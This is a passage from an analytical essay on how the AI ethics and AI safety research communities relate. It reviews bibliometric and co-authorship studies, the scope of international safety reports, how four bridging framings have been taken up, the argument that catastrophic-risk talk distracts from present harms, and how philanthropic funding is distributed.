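The two fields overlap most directly on value alignment, the problem of deciding which values an AI system should follow and getting it to follow them. About 31 per cent of both the bridging and the confrontational papers discuss normative and moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. Reward modelling, in which developers train a system on a learned estimate of what people prefer, shows a similar pattern. The bridging papers typically apply a method like this to an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. The confrontational papers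 express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

None of the four framings makes value alignment its central problem, although it is the topic the two communities already argue about most. People looking for common ground may have passed over it, perhaps because so much of that argument is hostile.

Technical work on robustness hardly features in these exchanges. About a fifth of the disengaged papers address resilience to attacks and unusual inputs, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers does. Papers in all three engaged modes mention discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do, but less often contribute methods for measuring or reducing unfairness. These fairness differences are not individually statistically significant, though they point the same way in every mode. We would expect this pattern if authors borrowed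 the other field's concerns without adopting its methods.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the 163 engaged papers and record each one's stance on particular risks and remedies. They have not compared its coding with independent human coding, so small differences mean little. The model recorded an endorsement in 71 per cent of cases, a qualified position in 26 per cent and outright rejection in only 1.4 per cent, so even most of the confrontational papers accept many of the risks and remedies they discuss.

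### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead of content. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language technology, AI ethics and secure AI between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords and had a language model discard those mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They then classified each author by the keywords in their papers and linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

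Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one community. The rate is 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. The overall rate is higher than both, which is consistent if the calculation includes only those two groups. For every 100 links between the groups, 73.5 per cent implies about 277 links within safety, and 68.2 per cent implies about 214 within ethics. That makes 491 internal links out of 591, or 83.1 per cent.

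Roytburg and Miller put 51 per cent of the authors in neither group, classing them as mixed because their papers contained keywords from both lists. They describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people who focus exclusively on one field, so they apparently left out every link involving a mixed author. If so, the figure doesn't measure collaboration by half the people in the network, including those most likely to connect the two communities.

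The remaining safety and ethics authors collaborate within their own group more than they would by chance. If authors in these numbers chose their partners at random, only about half of their links would stay within a group. The mixed authors are hard to interpret because the safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "explainability", which an ethics researcher might use without any interest in AI safety. Some mixed authors probably work in both fields, and others probably just use common words.

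Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the communities fragile, because the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. To test this, they kept the same network and shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The top 5 per cent then lay on 86.4 per cent of the paths, a statistically significant but very small difference. The concentration is therefore weak evidence of a divide between the two communities, since most paths run through a few prolific authors however the network is divided.

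Their data on distance are mixed too. Of all safety–ethics pairs, 16.9 per cent are linked by five or fewer co-authorship steps, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected under random labels. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors are linked this closely, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of a given colleague in AI ethics. Part of the apparent gap may reflect how loosely ethics researchers are connected to one another.

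Neither study set out to measure acceptance of a particular framing. A safety researcher could use layered evaluation regularly without writing a paper with an ethics researcher. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's detailed coding gives some indirect evidence, but evidence about companies and governments has to come from other sources.

### Two public bodies with a narrower remit

The largest official review of AI risk draws on both communities. Governments started it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its expert advisers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists people behind nearly every proposal to unite the two communities. Carina Prunkl, who criticised the division into near-term and long-term concerns, is one of two lead writers. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Tom Davidson, Raymond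 Douglas, Charlotte Stix and Stephen Casper are in the writing group, Alondra Nelson is a senior adviser, and Alan Chan and Matthijs Maas were informal reviewers.

Yet the 2026 edition covers less of what AI ethics studies than the 2025 edition did. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope because policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is most limited, and because other bodies already assess the broader effects. Roytburg and Miller's criticism that the 2025 edition largely neglected bias and fairness was somewhat unfair, since that edition did cover bias, but it fits the 2026 edition well.

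One of those other bodies, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, published a *Preliminary Report* (2026) with sections on human rights and democracy, on autonomy and child safety, and on security. Although this report covers both communities' subjects, an official could now read about loss of control in the other report without coming across discrimination. At international level, this resembles compartmentalised coexistence more than critical bridging.

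Contributors to the safety report did not necessarily agree with the change of scope, since its disclaimer says that the report may not represent the views of any individual who worked on it. The list of contributors shows that people from both communities are willing to work on a joint review, but it doesn't show that either community has accepted the other's priorities.

The British institute that helps run the report's secretariat went through a similar change. The UK government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its early plans included studying AI's effects on society. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it towards risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

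Ministers made that decision, so it is weak evidence of what safety researchers think. But it changed the remit of a leading AI evaluator, moving the institute away from AI ethics. It also shows how easily a government can undo a link between the two fields when that link depends on one institution's remit.

### Uptake of the agency framing

The table below gives the highest grade of acceptance that the evidence supports for each framing. The grades are judgements and describe the most receptive part of each community, not its typical member.

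| Framing | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Endorsement of the main concern | Adoption as a research method |
| Layered evaluation | Endorsement | Endorsement, and adoption of some methods |
| Power | Endorsement | Endorsement by some researchers |
| Audit | Changed practice, for the harms it studies | Changed practice, for the harms it studies |

FAccT's reviewers accepted Chan and colleagues' paper, so at least some ethics researchers thought the subject belonged at their conference. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed the concern more clearly. In 2025 she and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as they hand over more control. This is close to Chan and colleagues' second premise. However, Mitchell and her colleagues did not present agency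 as a way to unite the two communities. A person can also oppose autonomous agents while rejecting most of AI safety's other concerns.

The literature shows little sign that agency has become common ground. None of the codes that the model applied to at least three of the 163 engaged papers concerns the degree of agency that AI systems have. The closest are power-seeking by AI, which appears in 6 or 7 per cent of the papers in each mode, and human oversight and decision authority, which appears in 20 per cent of the bridging papers. Both fields now study agents, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that ethics researchers mostly examine what happens when people interact with agents, while safety researchers mostly examine what agents do by themselves or to one another.

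Only six of the engaged papers discuss whether AI systems that are safe individually are also safe together. Many agents built on the same components could fail in the same way at once, which would matter both to people worried about loss of control and to those worried about unreliable public services. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list this among their opportunities for joint work.

In AI safety and governance, the best evidence of adoption is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which selected its 30 agents partly by Chan and colleagues' criteria. Bengio and colleagues also say that agents pose greater risks because people have less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm. But safety researchers worried about autonomous machines long before 2023, so their interest in agents is poor evidence that they accepted this framing.

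The link between loss of control and harms such as rising rents would be new to safety researchers. If a safety team used the four characteristics to choose a study of rent-setting software, that would be much better evidence of acceptance. The two bibliometric studies could not have identified such a choice, because they examined finished papers and did not ask researchers why they picked their topics.

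### Uptake of layered evaluation

Both communities doubt that current tests prove what people say they prove. About 75 per cent of the engaged AI ethics papers and 76 per cent of the engaged AI safety papers discuss what counts as evidence for a safety claim. One ethics paper argues that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. A safety paper similarly argues that the probes researchers use to look for signs of truthfulness inside a model may only detect whether a sentence contains a negation.

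This agreement supports the first step of layered evaluation, but a better benchmark still tests only the capability layer. The coding does not show how many authors also want studies of users and society. Evaluation is a topic in 67 per cent of the coexisting papers, which engage least with the other field, compared with 49 per cent of the bridging papers and 34 per cent of the confrontational ones. Researchers in both fields criticise tests in much the same way, mostly without examining each other's positions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity for bridging is a joint account of what evaluations can establish.

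Bengio and colleagues agree that testing a model is not enough. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They also review effects that only evaluation at the other two layers would reveal, including excessive trust in automated advice, loneliness among some users of companion apps, and lower demand for early-career workers in some occupations. But they organise these risks by cause (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects) and do not ask evaluators to work at all three layers.

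The term "sociotechnical" has been adopted more widely than the method. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that recent calls for a sociotechnical approach may explain why coexistence is twice as common in safety papers as in ethics papers. On this reading, safety researchers adopted the language without integrating the concerns behind it. This is plausible but untested, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded "sociotechnical AI safety" as a separate category. They found it unclear what the term means in practice and how such work differs from the rest of AI safety.

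Some safety researchers have, for their own reasons, adopted methods from the interaction layer, especially randomised trials of whether AI helps novices with dangerous tasks. The experts whom Bo and colleagues surveyed valued research with people more than they practised it. Google DeepMind does not necessarily require results from all three layers before it releases a model, even though one of its teams proposed them. The strongest evidence of acceptance would be a developer delaying a release because of poor results at the systemic layer. No such case appears in the evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues or Reuel and colleagues collected, though neither team was looking for one.

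### Uptake of the power framing

Both communities write about power, but about different kinds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified papers by risk and assigned 75 to an AI ethics category for companies' influence over governance and regulation. They assigned 114 to an AI safety category for accumulative systemic risks and 20 to another for political destabilisation and coups. A paper could belong to up to three categories, so these figures measure how common a subject is, not how many researchers prioritise it.

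Concentration of AI power appears in about 25 of the 163 engaged papers. The share is similar among papers that bridge the two fields (15 per cent), confront the other field (19 per cent) or coexist with it (14 per cent). Attitudes to the other community therefore vary widely among papers that raise this concern.

The engaged papers agree more about competition. Between 14 and 16 per cent of each group discuss how racing discourages precautions, and they largely accept that it does. They disagree about whether developers and states can make credible promises to cooperate.

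Openness is the only one of 15 themes whose frequency differs significantly between the three groups. Bridging and coexisting papers often weigh the dangers of misuse against those of central control, while confrontational papers hardly discuss misuse. On the ethics side, one paper argues that open weights protect users if a company changes its strategy, and another argues that supposedly open access can still be colonial if it costs too much. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the literature describes the disagreement well but lacks technical answers to it.

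Official acceptance has declined in at least one case. The 2025 edition of the safety report had a section on market concentration and the failures that could follow if everyone relied on a few suppliers. In the 2026 edition, India's technology minister mentions concentration of power in a foreword, but it appears in no section heading. That edition's two sections on systemic risks cover labour market effects and threats to human autonomy.

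Adoption of the power framing is also hard to find because companies have little reason to write limits on their own power into their safety policies. The joint sponsorship of California's law on advanced models is weaker evidence for this framing than for audit, because it depends on a belief about why harm occurs.

### Uptake of audit

Audit has gained more acceptance than the other three framings. Researchers in both fields study it on a similar scale. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned 153 papers to an ethics category for internal and external audits and 150 to a safety category for risk assessments and audits. Legislators have made some forms of audit compulsory.

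Audits have also changed what companies do. In AI ethics, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported in 2019 that three companies had reduced their facial analysis systems' errors on darker-skinned women after a public audit by Buolamwini and Gebru. In AI safety, Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That year, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing risks from more capable models.

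Some of the tests behind the added safeguards are not audits in the strict sense, because developers ran them and wrote the criteria themselves. More importantly, each case concerns harms that one community already cared about. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need safety researchers to accept their findings, and developers already recognized the danger of biological weapons without input from ethics researchers. Both communities therefore accept checking as a practice, but these cases don't show that they accept a common audit.

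Of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields, 13 address public oversight, including audits and incident reports, but only one of the 21 bridging papers from AI ethics does. Ethics researchers developed many of the methods used in oversight, and seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers discuss it, so the low count does not mean that they neglect the subject. When they write about both oversight and AI safety, they seem more likely to do so while opposing the safety field's approach, though this conclusion is tentative because it rests on only eight papers.

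Some safety researchers ask for things that ethics researchers have wanted for years, such as reporting standards that are independent of the companies under audit, so the two sides may agree on this without knowing it. Nobody appears to have counted how many audits have used specialists from both fields to test the same system for discrimination and dangerous capabilities. That count would be the most direct measure of whether auditing brings the two fields together.

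### A shared association

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most deliberate attempt to bring the communities together. The CDAC Network, an alliance of humanitarian organisations that has joined IASEAI, says the association grew out of the Bletchley Park summit. A steering committee under the computer scientist Stuart Russell first met in May 2024, and the association became a nonprofit that November. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025).

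The conference speakers came from both AI ethics and AI safety. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* lists Margaret Mitchell and Geoffrey Hinton among them. Hinton had once called the concerns of Timnit Gebru, Mitchell's co-author, less existentially serious than the prospect of AI taking over. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has since become an affiliate of the association. The CDAC Network's director sits on the association's council and chairs a working group on transparency and the "right to know", a typical concern of AI ethics.

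However, much of the association's known support comes from AI safety. The Future of Life Institute announced a recommended grant of $1.85 million in the month of the first conference (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025) and another of $1.95 million later (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026). The institute was also behind the pause letter that Mitchell and her co-authors had criticised. Her willingness to speak at the conference does not show what she thinks of its funder or of AI safety's priorities.

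The association has not adopted any of the four framings. Its stated mission is to ensure that AI systems operate "safely and ethically", which names both aims without explaining how they are related. Roytburg and Miller point out that its call for papers still tended to separate safety and ethics into different tracks, so a researcher could attend and hear only familiar arguments.

The association has at least given critics of this arrangement a place to publish. Roytburg and Miller's final version appeared in its proceedings in July 2026. They recommend joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They also propose a benchmark that requires a model to resist attempts to defeat its safeguards while treating different groups fairly. If the association adopted either idea, it would be selecting different work because of a bridge,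 which is the strongest grade of acceptance. It would also produce the missing evidence, since anyone could count how many of the resulting papers the two communities later used.

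## Money, staff and research time

A joint conference track takes little money or time. Most other ways of connecting AI ethics and AI safety use money or researchers' time that could have gone elsewhere, and the two communities already argue about which one is taking the other's share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide between them as a continuing struggle over scarce resources, including attention and funding.

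### The distraction argument

Many ethics researchers believe that AI safety takes resources away from their work. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts both money and lawmakers' attention. A few months earlier, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes, *Nature* had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument runs as follows:

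1. Attention, political effort and money for AI's problems are limited.
2. Talk of catastrophic risk draws them away from present harms.
3. Present harms therefore receive less than they otherwise would.

Whether concern about catastrophic risk draws resources away from work on present harms is a factual question, and the answer may differ between public attention, policy and funding. Some resources are clearly limited, so giving more to one concern leaves less for the other. A newspaper has one front page, and a regulator has a fixed number of staff this year. But public interest in AI can grow, and a donor who starts to worry about extinction may take the money from malaria nets, not from research on bias.

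### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style.

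Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. The last column accounts for the researchers testing many hypotheses at once.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
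| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | February | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | +0.25 | Yes |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| | June | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | May | −0.42 | Borderline (p = .051) |
| | June | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall in perceived impact in May supports the distraction argument, and the larger June experiment did not replicate that fall. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

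*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi more cautiously report no consistent evidence for it. Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Participants can also rate every risk 9 out of 10, whereas an editor or a minister has to choose between them.

Behaviour outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Several well-known critics, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster during the wave of extinction stories in spring 2023. In a simple statistical model of Google searches from 2022 and 2023, greater interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and somewhat fewer for copyright. For most other ethics topics and organisations, the effect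 was indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely given how much AI news there was.

Present harms may attract more public attention than the risk of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Concern rises more when messages mention lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. A safety campaign based on these results would talk more about present harms, though not necessarily about discrimination or surveillance, which ethics researchers have studied most.

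### Policy

In October 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Buolamwini called the order comprehensive. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. At the Bletchley Park summit, held days after the order, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international and national processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation.

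Some later decisions fit the distraction argument better. The EU code's drafters dropped discrimination from the risks that developers must always assess, the UK's institute stopped working on bias, and the 2026 international safety report omitted bias. Each had a limited list or remit, and catastrophic or security risks filled it.

Worry about extinction was probably not the only reason bias received less attention. British ministers redirected their institute towards crime and national security, and a developer told Reuel and colleagues that it played down bias because of the political climate. When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he ended its provisions on both bias and dangerous capabilities. The policy evidence therefore supports a limited version of the distraction argument, in which one set of harms can displace the other from a particular list, but both can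 also gain or lose attention together.

### Grants

Very few people decide who receives grants, so findings about public attention do not settle whether AI safety diverts grant money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it. These two people may have quite different priorities from the public. They also have to divide a budget, and their grants often last several years, so a change in public mood may take a long time to affect what organisations receive.

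The grants show no collapse in support for AI ethics after the pause letter. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which raised the yearly average from about $114,000 to $443,000. Over the same period, Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The foundations might have given more if nobody had mentioned extinction, or less, since some may have acted to balance the debate.

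The sources of AI safety funding are also evidence against the claim that it diverts money from AI ethics. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large funders have been in the field for a long time and few new donors have arrived. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and is increasing its spending on both. If it were less interested in AI safety, it would more likely spend the money on those causes than on research into biased algorithms.

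AI safety more plausibly diverts people than money from AI ethics. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talented staff. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation it supports, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Some recipients might otherwise have worked in AI ethics, and counting how many came from each field would test this.

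Present harms can also be neglected even if AI safety has taken no resources from work on them. An ethics researcher who wants more money for work on discrimination can argue from the scale of the harm and doesn't need to prove that anyone diverted funds.

### What the funding totals count

Much of the money for public-interest work on AI now comes through Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* set out the coalition's plans in October 2025. The $500 million covers five years and appears to include the foundations' own grants as well as a common fund. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first awards from the common fund, including $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and DAIR, and $3 million for a project led by Data & Society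 on how communities can influence AI.

The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, also funds community work. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million to explore how AI could help the people they serve. Many are arts groups, local newsrooms and support services that do no research on AI ethics.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures for more than a dozen AI safety funders. The table compares some of the largest amounts with two government programmes and a gift of computing power.

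| Source of money | Amount | What the amount counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Commitments, some for several years, to technical AI safety, security and building the field |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025 | Gifts to AI safety that it directed, mostly from other donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $64 million in 2026 | Gifts from its main round, mostly to reduce existential risk from AI |
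| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | "AI resilience" grants it was finalising in June 2026, including biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people |
| Humanity AI (2026) | $500 million over five years | Grants on democracy, education, culture, labour and security |
| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million | A fund pooled by the AI Security Institute, companies and philanthropies |
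| AI Forge, United States | About $1.5 million per award | One-year university projects on making AI reliable and controllable |
| NVIDIA | $250 million over five years | The stated value of computing power for British research on agents' safety and security |

These figures can't be added into a meaningful total because some cover one year and others five, some are promises rather than payments, and the same dollar can be counted twice when one funder gives to another. Totals differ even for a single funder. Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to AI safety at $351 million, while Manifund gets $409 million by adding two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists. One of those lists covers catastrophic risks more broadly, but the public lists also omit some large grants.

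The amounts also exclude what government institutes spend on their own staff, what research councils give universities through ordinary grants, and what companies pay their own safety and ethics teams. If universities and research councils support most work in AI ethics, the table understates that field's funding.

AI safety still receives much more philanthropic money than AI ethics. Spread evenly over five years, Humanity AI's $500 million comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Humanity AI's total also covers education and the arts. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is 320 times AI Now's grant from Humanity AI, though AI Now has other sources of income.

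A governance researcher, speaking about the IASEAI conference, told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence". The Future of Life Institute gave IASEAI $1.95 million, more than a quarter of the $7.08 million in grants that the institute lists for 2025. The conference would probably have been smaller without safety money, but an ethics researcher may reasonably wonder how far the host can favour priorities that its funder does not share.

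### Industry money

Funders disagree about whether to accept money from AI companies. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation, which supports AI safety in Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that by default it would donate its shares in the for-profit AI companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its decisions on AI policy grants do not affect its own wealth.

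Some funders work with AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that leading developers and philanthropies set up together in 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft contribute to the UK's Alignment Project. In October 2026, the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI.

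The case for academics cooperating with companies is partly practical, because companies have the computing power, the newest models and the records of how people use them. One expert told Bo and colleagues that companies doing risky research should follow academic standards, which is easier to arrange if academics work with them. Others distrusted what companies produce. A manager at a nonprofit pointed out that laboratories have a business incentive to make their models look robust, and thought people were too quick to assume that the laboratories' scientists must be right.

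A company can influence research without falsifying anything, by paying for honest studies of one question and not funding studies of a more awkward one. Bo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps readers judge existing studies, but it does not get the neglected questions studied. They also suggest that nonprofits stand between companies and researchers. This would address the problem better if the nonprofit chose the questions itself and could survive a company withdrawing its funding.

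Conditions on how grantees spend the money matter too. The OpenAI Foundation gives its community grants without restrictions and lets recipients use any company's products, or none, so they don't have to promote ChatGPT. But the foundation still chooses the recipients, and a small newsroom that hopes for another grant may hesitate to investigate OpenAI.

Industry money would be a particular problem for a joint project. Some ethics researchers already suspect that talk of extinction serves the industry, and company funding for a study of catastrophic risk would confirm their suspicion. The project would have to meet the stricter partner's standards, so a safety group might have to turn down computing power it could have used. An ethics group that refused all company support might have to do without the access a safety group could arrange.

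### What human research costs

The money matters most for research on people. Bo and colleagues asked respondents how much various obstacles had affected their research with human participants, from 0 for no effect to 4 for a large one. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. Worries about careers and publication averaged about 1. The groups of researchers did not differ significantly on time, money or access to participants, so these shortages are not unique to AI ethics.

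One interviewee, a technical researcher, had fully planned a $300,000 neuroscience study of how people interact with AI but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another interviewee estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 a paper. A third said that field studies depend on building partnerships and might take ten times as long for a smaller result. Recruitment can also fail. Scammers posed as qualified participants in one student's study, which needed several rounds.

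Each of these two prices comes from a single interviewee, and they are for very different kinds of work. Many studies of people cost far less than a neuroscience experiment. Bo and colleagues did not pay their own participants, and two interviewees said their laboratories gave them enough support.

Money would not remove every obstacle. Several junior researchers said that their supervisors or departments discouraged or did not value work with human participants. One doctoral student planned to fit in the questions that mattered while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Co-supervision, which Bo and colleagues recommend, would probably help that student more than a grant.

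### A $3 million fund

Suppose a fund with $3 million currently pays only for computational papers, and its managers move a tenth of it to human research. At the interviewees' prices, the exchange is

$300,000 ÷ $1,000 per paper = 300 papers

The direct costs of a paper are less than $1,000, so the money the fund would spend on one human study could cover those of at least 300 papers. On these figures, a manager who counts publications would not make the change.

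But the figure of $1,000 leaves out salaries. If a paper takes one researcher four months, and a researcher costs $120,000 a year, each paper costs about $41,000, and $300,000 pays for seven of them. If the human study also needs two researchers for a year on top of its $300,000, its full cost is $540,000, or about 13 papers. These salaries are assumptions, but any realistic figure would bring the ratio far below the hundreds.

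Time is also a limit. At four months each, 300 papers would take 100 years of one person's work, so the fund could get them for $300,000 only if somebody else was already paying the researchers. Coefficient Giving, which has over $1 billion to commit this year, says its main limit is its staff's time. Experts surveyed by Bo and colleagues also rated time as a bigger obstacle than money.

The sum also leaves out the value of the findings. One good study of users may be worth more than 300 papers that all use a benchmark that does not measure harm, but if the study is badly designed, the fund has lost $300,000 and the papers it could have funded. A cautious manager could start with a cheaper pilot and pay for the full study only if the pilot found an effect that the benchmarks had missed.

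### What each framing would move

The table below lists what proposers and their allies have asked for and how those requests would probably affect budgets. The first column comes from their texts, and the other two are inferences.

| Framing | Stated demand | Where resources would go | What could receive less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Ways to measure agency and anticipate its harms (Chan and colleagues) | Forecasting and tests of agents | Audits of simple scores |
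| Layered evaluation | Study of users and society as well as models (Weidinger and colleagues) | Human trials, field studies and long-term monitoring | Inexpensive benchmark papers |
| Power | More historians and social scientists (Zwetsloot and Dafoe); the break-up of large technology firms (AI Now Institute) | Independent institutions and competition policy | Safety work that depends on companies |
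| Audit | A common system for reporting flaws (Longpre and colleagues) | Databases, secure testing sites and legal help for testers | Each community's separate tools |

None of these demands specifies an amount or a programme to cut. Bo and colleagues come closest by asking funders to allow for the higher cost of human research. They also criticise the wording of past calls for proposals, which focused mainly on technical alignment work and so discouraged other applicants.

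The agency framing would strain ethics researchers' time more than safety funders' budgets, because the funders already pay for forecasts and tests of agents, while ethics researchers who joined in would have to change direction. To share the burden, a safety funder could pay ethics researchers to study rent-setting software or agents in welfare offices, which Chan and colleagues' argument covers but safety funders have less reason to support.

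AI safety funders would pay most of the cost of layered evaluation, because the human and field studies are expensive and these funders have the larger budgets. Ethics researchers might also lose out, because a funder persuaded to pay for research on people could spend all the money on large randomised trials and provide no more for interviews with affected communities.

Under the power framing, safety funders would have to support institutions that might oppose AI companies. Safety researchers need to test those companies' models, and a safety group could lose early access to them as a result. Much of the work would also be political, such as supporting a competition authority, and would not produce papers that either field could use to judge young researchers.

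Shared audit facilities need money for a secure testing site, a register and lawyers before they produce any results. A government could cover these costs by charging AI companies. The AI ethics and AI safety communities would also have to share control over which tests the site runs first.

Safety funders could make a noticeable difference to many ethics groups with a small share of their money. One per cent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit would be $10 million, as much as Humanity AI is offering in its whole open call for community-led projects. Moving that amount would hardly affect AI safety, but it would make the ethics groups more dependent on a funder whose priorities they dispute.

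Eligibility rules may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of funding. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new AI safety organisations, automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk from AI. Humanity AI's call covers education, labour and culture. A project to test the same models for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities might struggle to qualify for either. The two funders could each set aside part of their budget for such projects, which would require less sacrifice than most of the changes above.

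### Whose ranking guides spending

Many governments put economic development ahead of preventing either present harms or future catastrophes, which the AI ethics and AI safety communities often treat as the only two choices. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, examined 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. Every strategy strongly emphasises economic development. Nigeria, for example, links AI to its aim of becoming a trillion-dollar economy.

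The risks discussed in the documents are mostly disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybercrime and lost jobs. Concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology and loss of control hardly appear. These priorities are closer to those of AI ethics than those of AI safety, but both sets of risks rank below growth.

Iluobe and Selvan want governments to give more weight to the neglected risks. They argue that the trade-off between safety and development is largely artificial, and that decisions about infrastructure and standards will be hard to reverse. This is a good argument for taking part early in setting international rules, which costs little. It is weaker as an argument about spending, because a health ministry that pays for an AI safety institute has less for clinics. The study also did not measure actual budgets. Iluobe and Selvan coded what governments emphasise in public,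 which governments do not always fund.

The people who allocate most of the money in the funding table work far from these ministries. Iluobe and Selvan report that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions. Ethics funders are not necessarily more open. Humanity AI's open call invites communities to set the agenda but accepts applications only from nonprofits based in the United States, so a group in Nairobi studying data labellers' working conditions could not apply.
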